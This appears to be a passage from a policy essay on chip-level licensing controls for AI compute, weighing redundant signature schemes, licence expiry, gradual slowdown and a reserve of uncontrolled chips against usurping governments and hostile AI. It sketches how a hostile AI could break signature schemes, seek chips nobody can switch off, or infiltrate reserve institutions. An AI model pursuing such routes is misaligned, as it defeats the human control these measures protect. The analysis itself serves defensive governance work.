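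Using three different designs helps little against a government that can give orders to the chip designer, because the government could demand a bypass in all three. To guard against that, rival countries would have to build different parts, as in the proposal for duplicate guarantee processors. Variety should help more against an AI system, which would have to find several unrelated flaws. But if each search cost as little as the one that found HAWK's weakness, an attacker could search all three designs for $300,000.

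### Replaceable cryptography

The public key in Petrie's main design is part of the circuit, so nobody can repair the chip if the signature scheme is broken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same problem in other secure hardware, where owners have to replace the device once its built-in cryptography becomes unsafe. Replacing AI chips could take years, and until it was replaced, each chip that relied on the broken scheme would accept forged licences.

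A firmware update could install a new signature scheme, but that would make the update channel a more attractive target. A government that captured the channel could install a scheme for which it held the only key, so control would no longer be divided among several key holders. Requiring nearly all the key holders to approve a new scheme would help, but not in the most important emergency, when someone has learned to forge the old signatures. Chips then couldn't trust a signed message telling them to adopt new ones.

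Designers could prepare for a broken signature scheme by building two or three unrelated schemes into each chip and requiring valid signatures under all of them. If one scheme broke, the others would still prevent forgery, and the key holders could use them to approve its replacement. This is probably the most useful of the remedies against an AI that might suddenly break a scheme. It does much less against a government, which can pressure people instead of breaking the cryptography.

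### What chips do when signatures stop

Chips that stop as soon as their licences expire are hard to misuse, but anyone who can block renewals can shut them down or threaten to. To make disruption less dangerous, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. If chips renewed a 14-day licence every day, an attacker would have to cut them off for about two weeks before they stopped. However, key holders who wanted to stop a dangerous model by refusing to sign new licences would have to wait just as long.

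A gradual slowdown would be another compromise. If chips lost a tenth of their remaining speed each day after their licences expired, they would still run at about half speed after a week and at 4% after a month. Hospitals and other users would have time to protest or make other arrangements, but a usurper could keep using the chips during that time too.

If chips fell back to a baseline of permitted work instead of stopping completely, a government or hostile AI would have less leverage when threatening a shutdown. Nvidia's list of equipment that uses its chips includes medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a complete stop could do serious harm if the rules also covered small devices. But a usurper or hostile AI could also keep working within the baseline. A fallback is therefore better than a complete stop when the main danger is an attack on the licensing system, but not when it is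 the work done on the chips.

### Leaving some compute outside the system

Governments could also leave some chips with no remote controls, so that defenders would still have AI if someone took control of all the others. Suppose they set aside 2% of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly a quarter of what OpenAI used at the time, and it could run many copies of a model to search for intrusions and repair software. Governments could divide it among 40 institutions in different countries, such as legislatures, public laboratories and computer-security agencies.

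Each institution would have 10,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half their peak speed, these would take almost four months to complete 10²⁶ operations. Someone who gained control of the whole reserve and linked the chips could do the same work in three days, so it would be very important to keep the shares separate.

A reserve like this would be a good defense against a human usurper, who could seize the chips in one country but not the rest. It would be riskier against an AI system, which would have a strong reason to look for chips that nobody could switch off remotely. If each institution had an independent 5% chance of letting the AI in, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. An AI that got into one institution would have 10,000 chips to use against defenders with up to 390,000, but a common flaw could let it into many institutions at once.

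None of today's chips has these controls, so governments will have uncontrolled chips for years whether they plan to or not. But most of those chips are in the United States and belong to a few companies, so an American usurper could reach them more easily than foreign defenders could. A deliberate reserve of uncontrolled chips would have to place them with other holders.

The reserve chips could still report where they were and how much work they were doing. This would give other governments some warning if an institution misused its share, although they couldn't stop it remotely. People at the site could still cut the power, and an attacker with every signing key couldn't use them to restore it.
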